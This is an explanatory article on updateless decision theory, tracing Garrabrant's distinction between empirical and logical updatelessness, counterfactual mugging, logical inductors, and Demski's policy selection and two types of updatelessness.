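# Empirical and logical updatelessness: Scott Garrabrant's distinction and Abram Demski's "Two Types of Updatelessness"

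## Choosing without updating, from a coin to a digit of pi

In decision theory, an updateless agent chooses the action that its earlier, less informed self would have wanted, even if another action looks better once it has learned more. Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (27 October 2017) distinguishes empirical updatelessness, which means not updating on observations of the world, such as how a coin landed, from logical updatelessness, which means not updating on the results of computations, such as a distant digit of pi. It argues that the logical kind is much harder to achieve. Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (15 February 2018) instead distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where not updating benefits the agent in its actual situation, from "mixed-upside" cases, where it benefits only other possible versions of the agent. Both posts grew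 out of a debate that began on the forum LessWrong in 2009, much of it about a single thought experiment.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where the usual advice, to learn what you can and then do what looks best, seems to cost you money. Omega, a being that is always honest and can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking you for the $100.

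Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. Omega explains the rules only after the coin has landed, so you couldn't have made paying the cheaper option by signing a contract in advance to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. You will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying has no value. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so few if any of your counterparts collect the prize.

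One reader defended paying by supposing that the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega told you it would have given you $10,000 if you hadn't refused to pay $100 when it simulated asking you. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and while both outcomes were equally likely, you had every reason to want to be that person. Another reader answered that the outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed, and that paying $100 now doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting $10,000.

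An agent that doesn't update still relies on the probabilities it started with, so the value of paying also depends on what else seemed possible beforehand. Commenters invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega is p and the chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33.

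### Choosing a policy from the prior

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, you would refuse to pay under both causal and evidential decision theory, the two theories philosophers discuss most. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and evidential decision theory counts whatever the act is evidence for. Since the coin has already landed, paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one.

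Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what readers came to call updateless decision theory (UDT), under which the agent pays. It describes a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. S also has a list of programs it cares about, each a way the world might run, and a weight for how much each one counts. For each possible output, S works out how those programs would run if it returned that output on input X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. S keeps the programs that X contradicts, whereas a Bayesian would first remove them and rescale the weights of the rest, though S can safely ignore any program that its output does not affect.

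In the mugging, S's output affects the heads world because that world contains Omega's prediction of S. If the agent starts with $100 and S pays when asked, the agent ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent has $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before, and S still calculates the same difference after hearing that the coin landed tails.

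Dai's first version evaluated outputs for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of both that version and Dai's revision, UDT1.1, in which the agent evaluates whole policies. A policy is a function f from everything the agent might observe to what it will do. The agent computes, for every available f,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of all the programs, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability that E is what happens if the agent implements f. No observation appears anywhere in the formula. The agent finds the best policy f\*, and only then looks at its input X and does f\*(X). An agent that remembers f\*, McAllister adds, need never calculate an expected utility again, and Garrabrant's claim that empirical updatelessness is easy rests on that feature.

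Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent does at least as well by choosing a policy as by conditioning on everything it sees. Conditioning on everything is itself a policy the agent could choose, whereas an agent that always conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. They trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated choosing global policies in 1994.

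This may not persuade someone who has seen tails and cares only about the money they can still gain or lose. The main argument for paying is reflective consistency, the property of an agent that has no wish to replace its own way of deciding. Suppose an agent can rewrite itself, the day before the toss, into one that pays. The rewrite is worth $4,950 by the agent's ordinary calculation, so it accepts. An agent that updates and refuses to pay will therefore not stay that way if it can foresee such games and edit itself. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness, and that reflectively inconsistent theories are not worth studying because an AI would soon discard them. A UDT agent has no such motive to rewrite itself, because its policy is already to pay.

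The argument is weaker for an agent that had no chance to prepare. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal agent that will soon face its own copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1. Given the chance before it is copied, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate. But a causal agent's rewrites help only with problems that begin afterwards. If a blackmailer took the agent's original source code earlier and predicts its behaviour from that, the agent sees no benefit in changing, because it cannot causally affect the prediction. So wanting to be consistent from now on does not settle Nesov's case, where you hear of the game too late. UDT handles the case by applying the earlier standpoint to every decision, including those no past self considered. Reflective consistency is therefore a strong reason to build an agent that way, but it gives an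 agent already built otherwise much less reason to hand over the money.

### The 10,000th digit of pi

In September 2009 Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would pay if it were even. To someone who has not computed the digit, even and odd are equally likely, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. Nesov was challenging the intuition that a logical truth, unlike a coin toss, could not have turned out differently.

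The difficulty lies in Omega's prediction. To find out what an agent would do on tails, Omega can run the agent's program with "tails" as the input. But no possible world has an odd 10,000th digit of pi, so it is unclear what Omega should run to find out what the agent would do if the digit were odd.

Nesov's answer was that Omega edits the agent's code. He illustrated it with the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Because this digit is odd, the agent receives $10,000 only if it would have handed over $100 had the digit been even. Suppose its program computes the digit, tests whether it is odd, and hands over $100 only if it is. The unaltered program hands over $100, but this doesn't show what the agent would do if the digit were even. So Omega replaces the test with "false" and runs the altered program. The altered program keeps its money, so the agent gets nothing.

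According to Nesov, the coin case involves the same operation, because Omega again replaces one piece of the agent's knowledge with another and looks at what follows. However, the coin's outcome is stored in a single explicit variable, while the parity of a digit might result from complicated machine code in which no single expression represents it. Nesov thought Omega could work out which part to change from the meaning of the problem. He also suggested treating the digit's position as the random element, so that a choice between positions 10,000 and 10,001 replaces the coin toss.

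A commenter, apparently Dai, asked whether Nesov would still pay if the problem were about the parity of the 10,000th positive integer, or of 0, and how Omega would compute a counterfactual in which 0 is odd. The commenter later objected more generally that, given an agent's source code, there is no objective fact about what the agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even, so whatever Omega computes will depend on arbitrary details of Omega's own code. This matters for the argument from reflective consistency, because an agent that knew Omega's code and stood to win enough would rewrite itself to make Omega's calculation come out in its favour. If problems like this count, then no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent. The commenter exempted the physical coin, and also a variant in which Omega works out what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since Omega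 then just runs the unaltered code on a given input.

Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. The agent learns a coin's outcome through an identifiable observation. The 10,000th digit of pi is slightly more complicated, but it is still independent of most of what the agent knows. In his example, all the agent's knowledge of the digit comes from one procedure, so Omega can vary that procedure's result and trace the effects. So much of arithmetic depends on 1 being odd that changing this fact in the same way would be hard, and how to do it is far from obvious. When another commenter raised contradictions, Nesov answered that there were none, because replacing the code that computes a digit with a 7 yields a valid but different program. He conceded that a lot depends on how Omega interprets the question.

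Dai then proposed an interpretation that avoids impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by editing and simulating the agent, an agent whose test has just returned "odd" cannot tell whether the digit is really odd or the agent is the edited copy. It should therefore act as though it does not know the digit, and pay, while still believing that a logical truth could not be otherwise. This turns logical uncertainty into uncertainty about one's own code, and it works only if Omega predicts in that way. Nesov's reply has a similar limit. It explains how to do the surgery when the fact enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable place, but it gives no rule for other cases, which is what the objection had asked for.

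*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) treats the problem as one of agent design. The agent must settle on a decision algorithm now, while it gives even odds to the parity of the millionth digit of pi, although it will be able to compute the digit by the time Omega arrives. It would probably want an algorithm that pays even when faced with a proof of the digit's parity. One reader of that post thought the question still had no definite answer, because if the digit is odd, an agent that checks will find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which came out of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, starts from the more modest requirement that an agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay.

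### Logical uncertainty and the logical inductor

All these arguments assume that an agent can reasonably give even odds to a digit it has not computed. In 2009 Dai had only a placeholder for this, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities in some unspecified way. Standard probability theory does not fill this gap, because it does not allow for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but the agent has not had time to work out.

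*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces its subject with a computer whose algorithm you know but whose output you don't. The output might depend on a coin toss you did not see, in which case thinking won't help and you have to look at the coin. Or it might be the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, which you can work out by thinking alone. Bayes' theorem governs learning about the coin, but it fails for the digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, and cannot assign φ a probability of 10%.

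A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time. Its beliefs on day n, P_n, give each sentence a number between 0 and 1, which Garrabrant and colleagues interpret as a market price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If P_n(φ) = 0.5, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ on day n at 50 cents. A slow deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes theorems, for instance every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters by day n. Traders see the history of prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if it needs only polynomial time to produce each day's strategy. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, which guarantees that some prices balance supply and demand.

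Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by Boolean logic, with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has never risked more than 50 cents times t, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this condition as ruling out unbounded profit from a finite tolerance for risk. *Logical Induction* proves that computable markets of this kind exist.

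This condition rules out any lasting pattern of error that an efficient trader could detect, because the trader could exploit it for unlimited profit. Each sentence's price converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. In the limit, theorems have price 1, contradictions have price 0, and the prices obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns patterns well before the limit. If an efficient procedure generates a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2 and so on, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, even if the proof of φ_n will not appear until long after day n. Where efficient reasoners can find no pattern, the inductor's prices come to match the frequencies. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, it comes to give about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n, and likewise the roughly 50% to "the nth digit is even" that Nesov's problem requires.

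The guarantees hold in the limit or for large n, with poor bounds on how soon, so they do not determine the price of a claim about a particular digit on a particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. More importantly for the mugging, a logical inductor has a sequence of beliefs, P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, rather than a single prior. On a day when the price of "the 10,000th digit is even" is one half, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once the inductor has worked out that the digit is 8, the price is close to 1 and the same policy has an expected loss of about $100. The theory of logical induction does not determine which day's beliefs an updateless agent should choose from.

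## Why Garrabrant held that logical updatelessness is harder

Garrabrant spent about a year trying to work around the logical inductor's lack of a single prior before he made his October 2017 argument.

### Universal inductors

Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors* (2016) proposed a variant of logical induction that looks more like a Bayesian prior. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions, P_1, P_2 and so on, over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. A program must be able to compute P_n(σ), the probability on day n that the infinite string begins with the finite string σ, and no efficient trader may be able to exploit the sequence. The market runs without a deductive process to supply theorems. To apply the inductor to arithmetic, you pair each arithmetical sentence with a position in the string, where a 1 means that the sentence is true, and then condition P_n on the theorems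 proved by day n. Conditioning on the theorems of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and the same method works for set theory, which is why Garrabrant called the inductor universal.

An ordinary logical inductor obeys the laws of probability only in the limit, but each P_n of a universal inductor is a full probability distribution. Conditional probabilities therefore make sense on each day n, and the unconditioned P_n looks like the missing prior.

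Garrabrant tried to use a logical inductor as a prior. His agent follows UDT, with theorems in place of observations. A deductive process outputs logical facts, and a decision process chooses a policy for responding to whatever facts might be output. The decision process calculates each policy's expected utility over the worlds in which it chooses that policy, using the inductor's unconditioned probabilities.

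Garrabrant concluded that this agent is updateless about the wrong thing. A universal inductor represents uncertainty about which logical theory is true, but in the mugging the agent needs to be uncertain about what a computation will output. A short program can print all the digits of pi, so the string of digits has low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string). A string that matches pi for very many digits and then differs needs a longer program. Universal inductors favour strings with short programs, so a powerful one that has seen the early digits will predict the later ones correctly, even if nobody has told it to assume the axioms of arithmetic.

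In Nesov's version of the mugging, paying has a positive expected value only if the agent assigns a probability of at least about 1% to the digit being odd. An inductor that has learned the pattern assigns a far lower probability, so its best policy is to refuse, and it reaches this policy before conditioning on any theorem.

Garrabrant came to regard updatelessness about the logical system as mostly a distraction, along with early work on logical uncertainty that assigned probabilities to complete theories. One reader thought it was time to move on from that work but defended it as an analogy. In this reader's view, uncertainty about the answers of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells you whether any given program ever stops, was a useful model of uncertainty about a long computation.

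### A game with a hidden bit

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (April 2017) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10. Each day it gets the expected utility of both choices from its logical inductor and takes the one with the higher expected utility. Even in the simplest case, where its utility is proportional to the number it takes, the agent may take 5 forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that the agent would get nothing by taking 10. The bet is void unless the agent takes 10. The agent relies on the market price and takes 5, so the trader never loses money. This is the first obstacle, and the usual fix is to make the agent explore by taking an action whenever the inductor gives that action a probability below some small number ε. The agent then gathers evidence about both choices and learns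 to take 10 on nearly every day.

Exploration does not remove the second obstacle, which involves a predictor and a random bit b_n that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the agent makes its choice A_n on day n, it knows the bit and the predictor does not. The agent's utility is

U_n = A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)^1000

where Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0) is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 if the bit is 0. The agent always gets the number it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets a bonus of up to 100, which depends on how sure the predictor is that it would have taken 5 on a 0. Because of the exponent, the predictor has to be almost certain. At a probability of 99.9% the bonus is about 37, and at 99% it is less than 0.01.

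The predictor is a second logical inductor, much more powerful than the agent's, that learns each bit only after a long delay. Garrabrant also stipulates that it knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. With such a predictor, the four possible policies have these values:

| Policy | Utility if b = 1 | Utility if b = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 either way | 10 | 10 | 10 |
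| Take 10 if b = 1 and 5 if b = 0 | 110 | 5 | 57.5 |
| Take 5 either way | 105 | 5 | 55 |
| Take 5 if b = 1 and 10 if b = 0 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Taking 5 when the bit is 0 corresponds to handing Omega the $100. The agent would learn to take 5 if it had to choose before it knew the bit. The predictor foresees the agent's exploration, so a day on which the agent explored by taking 5 would bring 5 plus an even chance of 100, or 55 on average, against 10 for taking 10. (Garrabrant writes at this point that the agent would converge to 10, apparently by a slip.)

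An agent that knows the bit learns to take 10 on nearly every day. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so taking 10 is better by 5. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0. Its present choice does not affect that, so taking 10 is again better by 5. This assumes that the agent's exploration with one value of the bit is unrelated to what it would do with the other. The predictor expects the agent to take 10, so the bonus is almost nothing.

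Garrabrant grants that the game may seem contrived but thinks similar situations arise all the time. Someone with no secret may still decline to answer questions, even if doing so hurts them socially, so that declining reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players make the same kind of trade-off.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Garrabrant, gives an example in which Alice draws a card that is either high or low, with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties are set so that he does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If Alice would show a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob states one half and she loses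 25 cents. So before she looks, Alice wants to commit to hiding the card. Once she has seen that it is low, she could save 25 cents by showing it. Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

The result also matters for reflective consistency, which Garrabrant calls reflective stability. Before it learns the bit, an agent that foresees itself taking 10 either way expects a utility of 10. If it could commit to taking 5 either way, it would expect 55, so it has a reason to replace its way of deciding.

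A Bayesian agent using UDT would avoid the problem and get 57.5 on average. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same with a logical inductor. A Bayesian's beliefs are its prior conditioned on its observations, so you can recover the prior by leaving the observations out. A logical inductor's beliefs on day n also depend on how long the market has run and which traders have prospered, and you cannot get them by conditioning some original distribution on the theorems published so far. You can go back to an earlier day's prices, but then you lose everything the inductor has learned since, not just the one bit you wanted to forget. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were still working on this at the end of the year, when MIRI (2017) listed among its recent projects an attempt to devise a "Bayesian" logical inductor, whose beliefs could readily be understood as a conditioned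 prior.

Unlike digits of pi, the hidden bits cannot be calculated from the axioms. Garrabrant defines them as sentences that are independent of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, with truth values drawn at random, so the agent has to be told each bit, just as it would have to be told how a coin landed. The agent's failure is therefore closer to a failure of empirical updatelessness than of logical updatelessness, and it happens because a logical inductor supplies the agent's beliefs. The game is good evidence that nobody knew how to make such an agent updateless, but much weaker evidence that the results of computations are harder to set aside than observations are.

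### Handing control to a stronger agent

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* starts with the simple models in which updatelessness is well defined. The agent in these models is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and learns only by observing the world. It is therefore as powerful at the start as it will ever be. Garrabrant suggests thinking of it as a single agent that exists at the beginning of time and chooses a policy, while all the later agents just look up their observations and do what the policy prescribes.

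An agent that is not logically omniscient becomes more capable as it calculates. At the start, it cannot hold a policy that covers every logical fact its later selves might discover, so it has to choose a program for them to run. Formally, the program is still a policy. You can turn a table of responses into a program that does the necessary computations and then looks up the action, and you can treat any program as a table whose only input is the program's own output. But the agent may be unable to predict what its successors will do with a program, because this can require calculations it cannot do, whereas it could read their actions directly from a table.

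Garrabrant claims that empirical updatelessness is easy because the agent defers to a simple policy it understands, while logical updatelessness is hard because the agent must defer to a more powerful agent it does not understand. He derives the same difficulty from reflective stability, which requires that an agent's earlier and later selves never want different things. In his view, only a single centre of control that lasts for the agent's whole existence can ensure this. The centre must be simple enough for the weak early agent to follow, and the powerful later agent must keep working on its behalf.

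This makes logical updatelessness a case of robust delegation, Garrabrant's term (originally "subagent alignment") for the problem of how a weaker agent can get a more powerful one to act reliably on its behalf. The weaker agent starts out in control because it designs the stronger one, but it may lose that control. Garrabrant notes that in most applications the weaker agent is a human and the stronger one is an AI. His examples include getting an AI to accept correction (corrigibility) and to learn what people want (value learning).

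In the digit-of-pi case, however, the later agent has the same goals as the earlier one and knows more. The two conflict because the later agent has correctly worked out that the digit is even and so refuses to pay $100. People who delegate usually worry that the other party is incompetent or has different goals. Neither is the problem here, so the early agent needs more than an assurance that its successor will reason well.

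A reader of the post asked whether it would help if the weaker agent understood how the stronger one becomes powerful, meaning that it could verify some facts about the process but not enough to know exactly what would result. Garrabrant replied that some approaches to delegation, such as transparency and informed oversight, do require some understanding. He added that work on informed oversight even assumes that the overseen agent is less powerful than the overseer, though not exponentially less. Other approaches treat the stronger agent as a black box.

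His reply leaves open whether this kind of understanding would help with updatelessness, and logical inductors give some reason to doubt it. The proof that no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor shows something about how its beliefs develop, and you can check the proof without knowing what those beliefs will be. But the proof only guarantees good beliefs, and an agent with good beliefs about the digit will still refuse to pay unless something else in its design makes it pay.

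### Agents inside their environment

According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), Garrabrant reorganised the institute's theoretical research in 2017 under four headings: robust delegation, decision theory, embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world larger than itself) and subsystem alignment (how to keep an agent's parts from working against each other). *Embedded Agency* presents all four as aspects of one problem, understanding agents that are part of the world they act on.

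The survey introduces the problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, and his mind is large enough to hold the whole game. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. So he has empirical uncertainty but no logical uncertainty, like the agent in Garrabrant's simple models. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same materials. She cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about the world, so unlike Alexei, she needs logical updatelessness.

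Demski and Garrabrant list logical updatelessness under decision theory, as the problem of combining Dai's very Bayesian theory with the much less Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty. Their account of robust delegation also fits it. The initial agent has all the power, in that it decides what successor to make, but the successor has the power of greater intelligence. The successor also has to work out how to respect the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". In the mugging, the later agent has to act on the wishes of an earlier self that thought an even number might be odd.

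### Limited agents and ordinary observations

The informal argument of October 2017 compares agents that differ in two respects. The agent with the easy task has both unlimited computing power and purely empirical uncertainty. If its computing power is limited, its task is no longer easy. An agent that will make k yes-or-no observations needs a policy table with 2^k rows. Five observations require 32 rows, and twenty require more than a million. Even with five observations and two possible actions, the agent has 2^32 (over four billion) policies to choose from.

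Garrabrant's post does not include this calculation, but *Embedded Agency* makes the underlying point that there are far more ways to react to observations than there are actions. UDT requires the agent's smaller, earlier self to search through all of these ways. It also requires that self to foresee every situation, which is impossible for an agent that will later have to think of new possibilities. A limited agent would therefore often have to leave its successors a program even if they were only going to observe coin flips. Conversely, some policies for logical facts are very simple, such as "Pay Omega whatever the digit is", which does not require a successor that the early agent cannot understand.

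Part of the contrast holds despite this objection. All 2^k outcomes of k coin tosses are possible, and an agent can easily give each a probability. If the axioms settle k mathematical questions, only one of the 2^k sets of answers is consistent with them. An agent that cannot find that set may also be unable to tell which sets contradict the axioms.

The agent also can't be sure which questions are too hard for it. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* described a mugging in which the agent searches only for short proofs, the predictor can find proofs of medium length, and the "coin" is a mathematical statement that takes a long proof to settle. If the statement is true, the agent can pay $100. If it is false, the agent gets $10,000, provided the predictor can prove that the agent pays if the statement is true. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen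 if it refused. For all it knows, the statement has a disproof of medium length. The predictor could then prove "if the statement is true, the agent pays" about any agent, because a false statement implies everything, and even agents that refuse would get the reward. Ruling this out would take more than short proofs. Demski answered that a logical inductor could guess that the statement is hard, from experience or from assumptions used in cryptography. That may well be enough in practice, but with an ordinary coin the agent can know that it hasn't seen the result without making such a guess.

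The most direct difference is that a UDT agent can leave a coin's outcome out of its calculation, but it may still compute a withheld digit of pi while comparing policies. Garrabrant suggested strictly limiting the computation available to the part of the agent that chooses the policy. That part would treat any result it could not reach within the limit as an observation, and its policy would specify how to respond. The limit must be low enough to prevent it from computing the digit, yet high enough for the agent to choose sensibly. Demski's policy selection, which has an early stage of a logical inductor choose the policy, must strike the same balance.

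## Demski's policy selection and his two types

Five weeks after Garrabrant's post, Demski published *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which proposes a way to get most of the benefits of logical updatelessness without finding a prior over logical facts. The agent chooses a policy using its logical inductor's beliefs at an early stage, when it knows little. The policy then determines how the agent uses the inductor's beliefs at a much later stage.

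### Two stages of one inductor

On day n, when its inductor's beliefs are P_n, Demski's agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to the beliefs of a much earlier day, f(n). A policy here is a program that takes P_n as input and returns an action. The more obvious method would be to take the action with the highest expected utility according to P_n. Demski suggests the logarithm as one possible f. With base 2, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 would choose its policy using the beliefs of about day 20.

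Write m for f(n) and Π_n for the set of policies available on day n. The agent chooses the policy p in Π_n that maximises

E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )

and then applies p to P_n. Here E_m is the expected value according to the inductor on day m, and U(x) is the agent's utility on day x. The formula refers to an unspecified day x because n may be so large that the early market does not yet trade sentences that mention it. Demski expects this vagueness to do little harm, since the policy can look up sentences about the true n. To make the early prices good enough, Demski also assumes a market that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues considered only polynomial-time traders.

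The agent sometimes picks a policy at random, on days that the early market cannot predict. This way it keeps learning what different policies lead to, so it does not get stuck taking 5 when it could take 10. The set of policies also has to grow slowly. The agent otherwise picks the policy with the highest estimate, so if too many untested policies are added at once, it will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. If the chosen policy's estimate were consistently too high by δ, a trader could profit by betting against every policy with an estimate within some smaller margin ε of the best. That trader needs time to find those policies, which limits how fast new ones can be added, though Demski did not work out the exact rate.

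Demski partly accepts that this method just leaves the problem to whatever successor the early stage prefers, because a policy could be any program, including one that ignores P_n and forms its own beliefs. But in the problems people had studied, the useful policies were short programs that left most of the thinking to P_n, such as "take the action with the highest expected utility according to P_n". This partly addresses Garrabrant's worry about deferring to an agent you don't understand, because the early stage hands control to a short program and the more powerful later stage only supplies information. The early stage must still estimate how well the program will do with information that the early stage doesn't have yet. Demski wanted the policies to have some structure that made them legible, but the method chooses among them blindly.

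### The logical coin and Agent Simulates Predictor

In the pi-digit mugging, the inductor has determined by day n that the digit is even. If it gave 50/50 odds on the earlier day f(n), the early stage chooses the policy "pay, whatever P_n implies about the digit", and the agent pays. Demski claims that in the long run the agent converges to paying, as long as the coin is too hard for the market to compute by day f(n).

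Agent Simulates Predictor is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In the variant, which the pseudonymous cousin_it posted on LessWrong in 2011, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then gets it $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

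The original version used agents that search for proofs. The predictor had less computing power than the agent but a stronger set of axioms, so it could prove what the agent would do without simulating it. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the pseudonymous orthonormal notes that the agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's are consistent, and that taking both boxes is arguably right in that case. Orthonormal still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box yields nothing but cannot prove that it yields $1,000,000.

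With logical inductors, computing power is the only difference that matters, because a powerful enough inductor learns to trust stronger axioms. Demski gives the agent the beliefs P_n and the predictor only P_g(n), where g(n) is smaller than n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can predict the agent's policy and respond to it. The agent can anticipate this response at the early stage, so it chooses a policy of taking one box.

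The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. Suppose it puts in the $1,000,000 whenever it assigns at least 95% probability to the agent taking one box. The agent can then take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of nearly $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, an agent that takes one box with probability q gets an average of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), which is highest when q is 1.

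An agent using policy selection also refuses to pay when paying is a mistake. In XOR Blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster will occur, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An evidential agent that receives the letter may pay, since paying is evidence that no disaster will occur. But the chance of disaster is the same under either policy, so at the early stage the agent chooses to refuse. This saves the money, and the letter then comes only when there is a disaster.

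In another example, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. Policy selection chooses planting only if f(n) is so early that the agent does not yet know it exists. There may be no such stage if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent or with data from the agent's senses.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge, a problem whose analysis Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing deliberately is safe, so the agent should cross, but according to Demski's proof sketch it learns not to.

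The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ. Let φ be the claim that the agent gets 0 if it crosses, and suppose that by day f(n) the inductor has seen a proof of φ. Its early beliefs then give crossing a value of about 0, which is less than 5, so the best policy is to stay. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. So if φ is provable, it is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove φ. From then on, it crosses only when it explores, and each time the troll blows up the bridge.

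An agent that starts out believing, correctly, that it can cross safely will still find the proof. A slower-growing f only delays this, because f(n) eventually reaches a day when the proof is available. Troll Bridge therefore differs from the mugging, where the agent does better if its early stage knows less. In Troll Bridge, the agent is mistaken about what would happen if it crossed, and there is no fact it would do better to ignore.

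In a comment, Paul Christiano doubted the argument. He suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a sentence is proved, the trader loses its money once there is a proof that crossing is bad. He granted that an inductor whose prices move more gradually might block the proof, and said someone should check this more thoroughly.

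Demski's later post *Troll Bridge* compares the Troll Bridge problem with the Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smokers get cancer more often. In the post's version of Troll Bridge, the agent would cross only if its own logic were inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge in that case. Most people find it absurd to refuse to smoke in the first problem or to refuse to cross in the second.

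### How early is early enough

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", but argued that it solved more problems at once than any other such trick. The main difficulty is that the theory doesn't determine f. If f(n) is too early, the agent's beliefs are so poor that it may choose a terrible policy. If f(n) is too late, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in muggings with easier logical coins, but it takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that is uncertain about easier facts must take crazier possibilities seriously.

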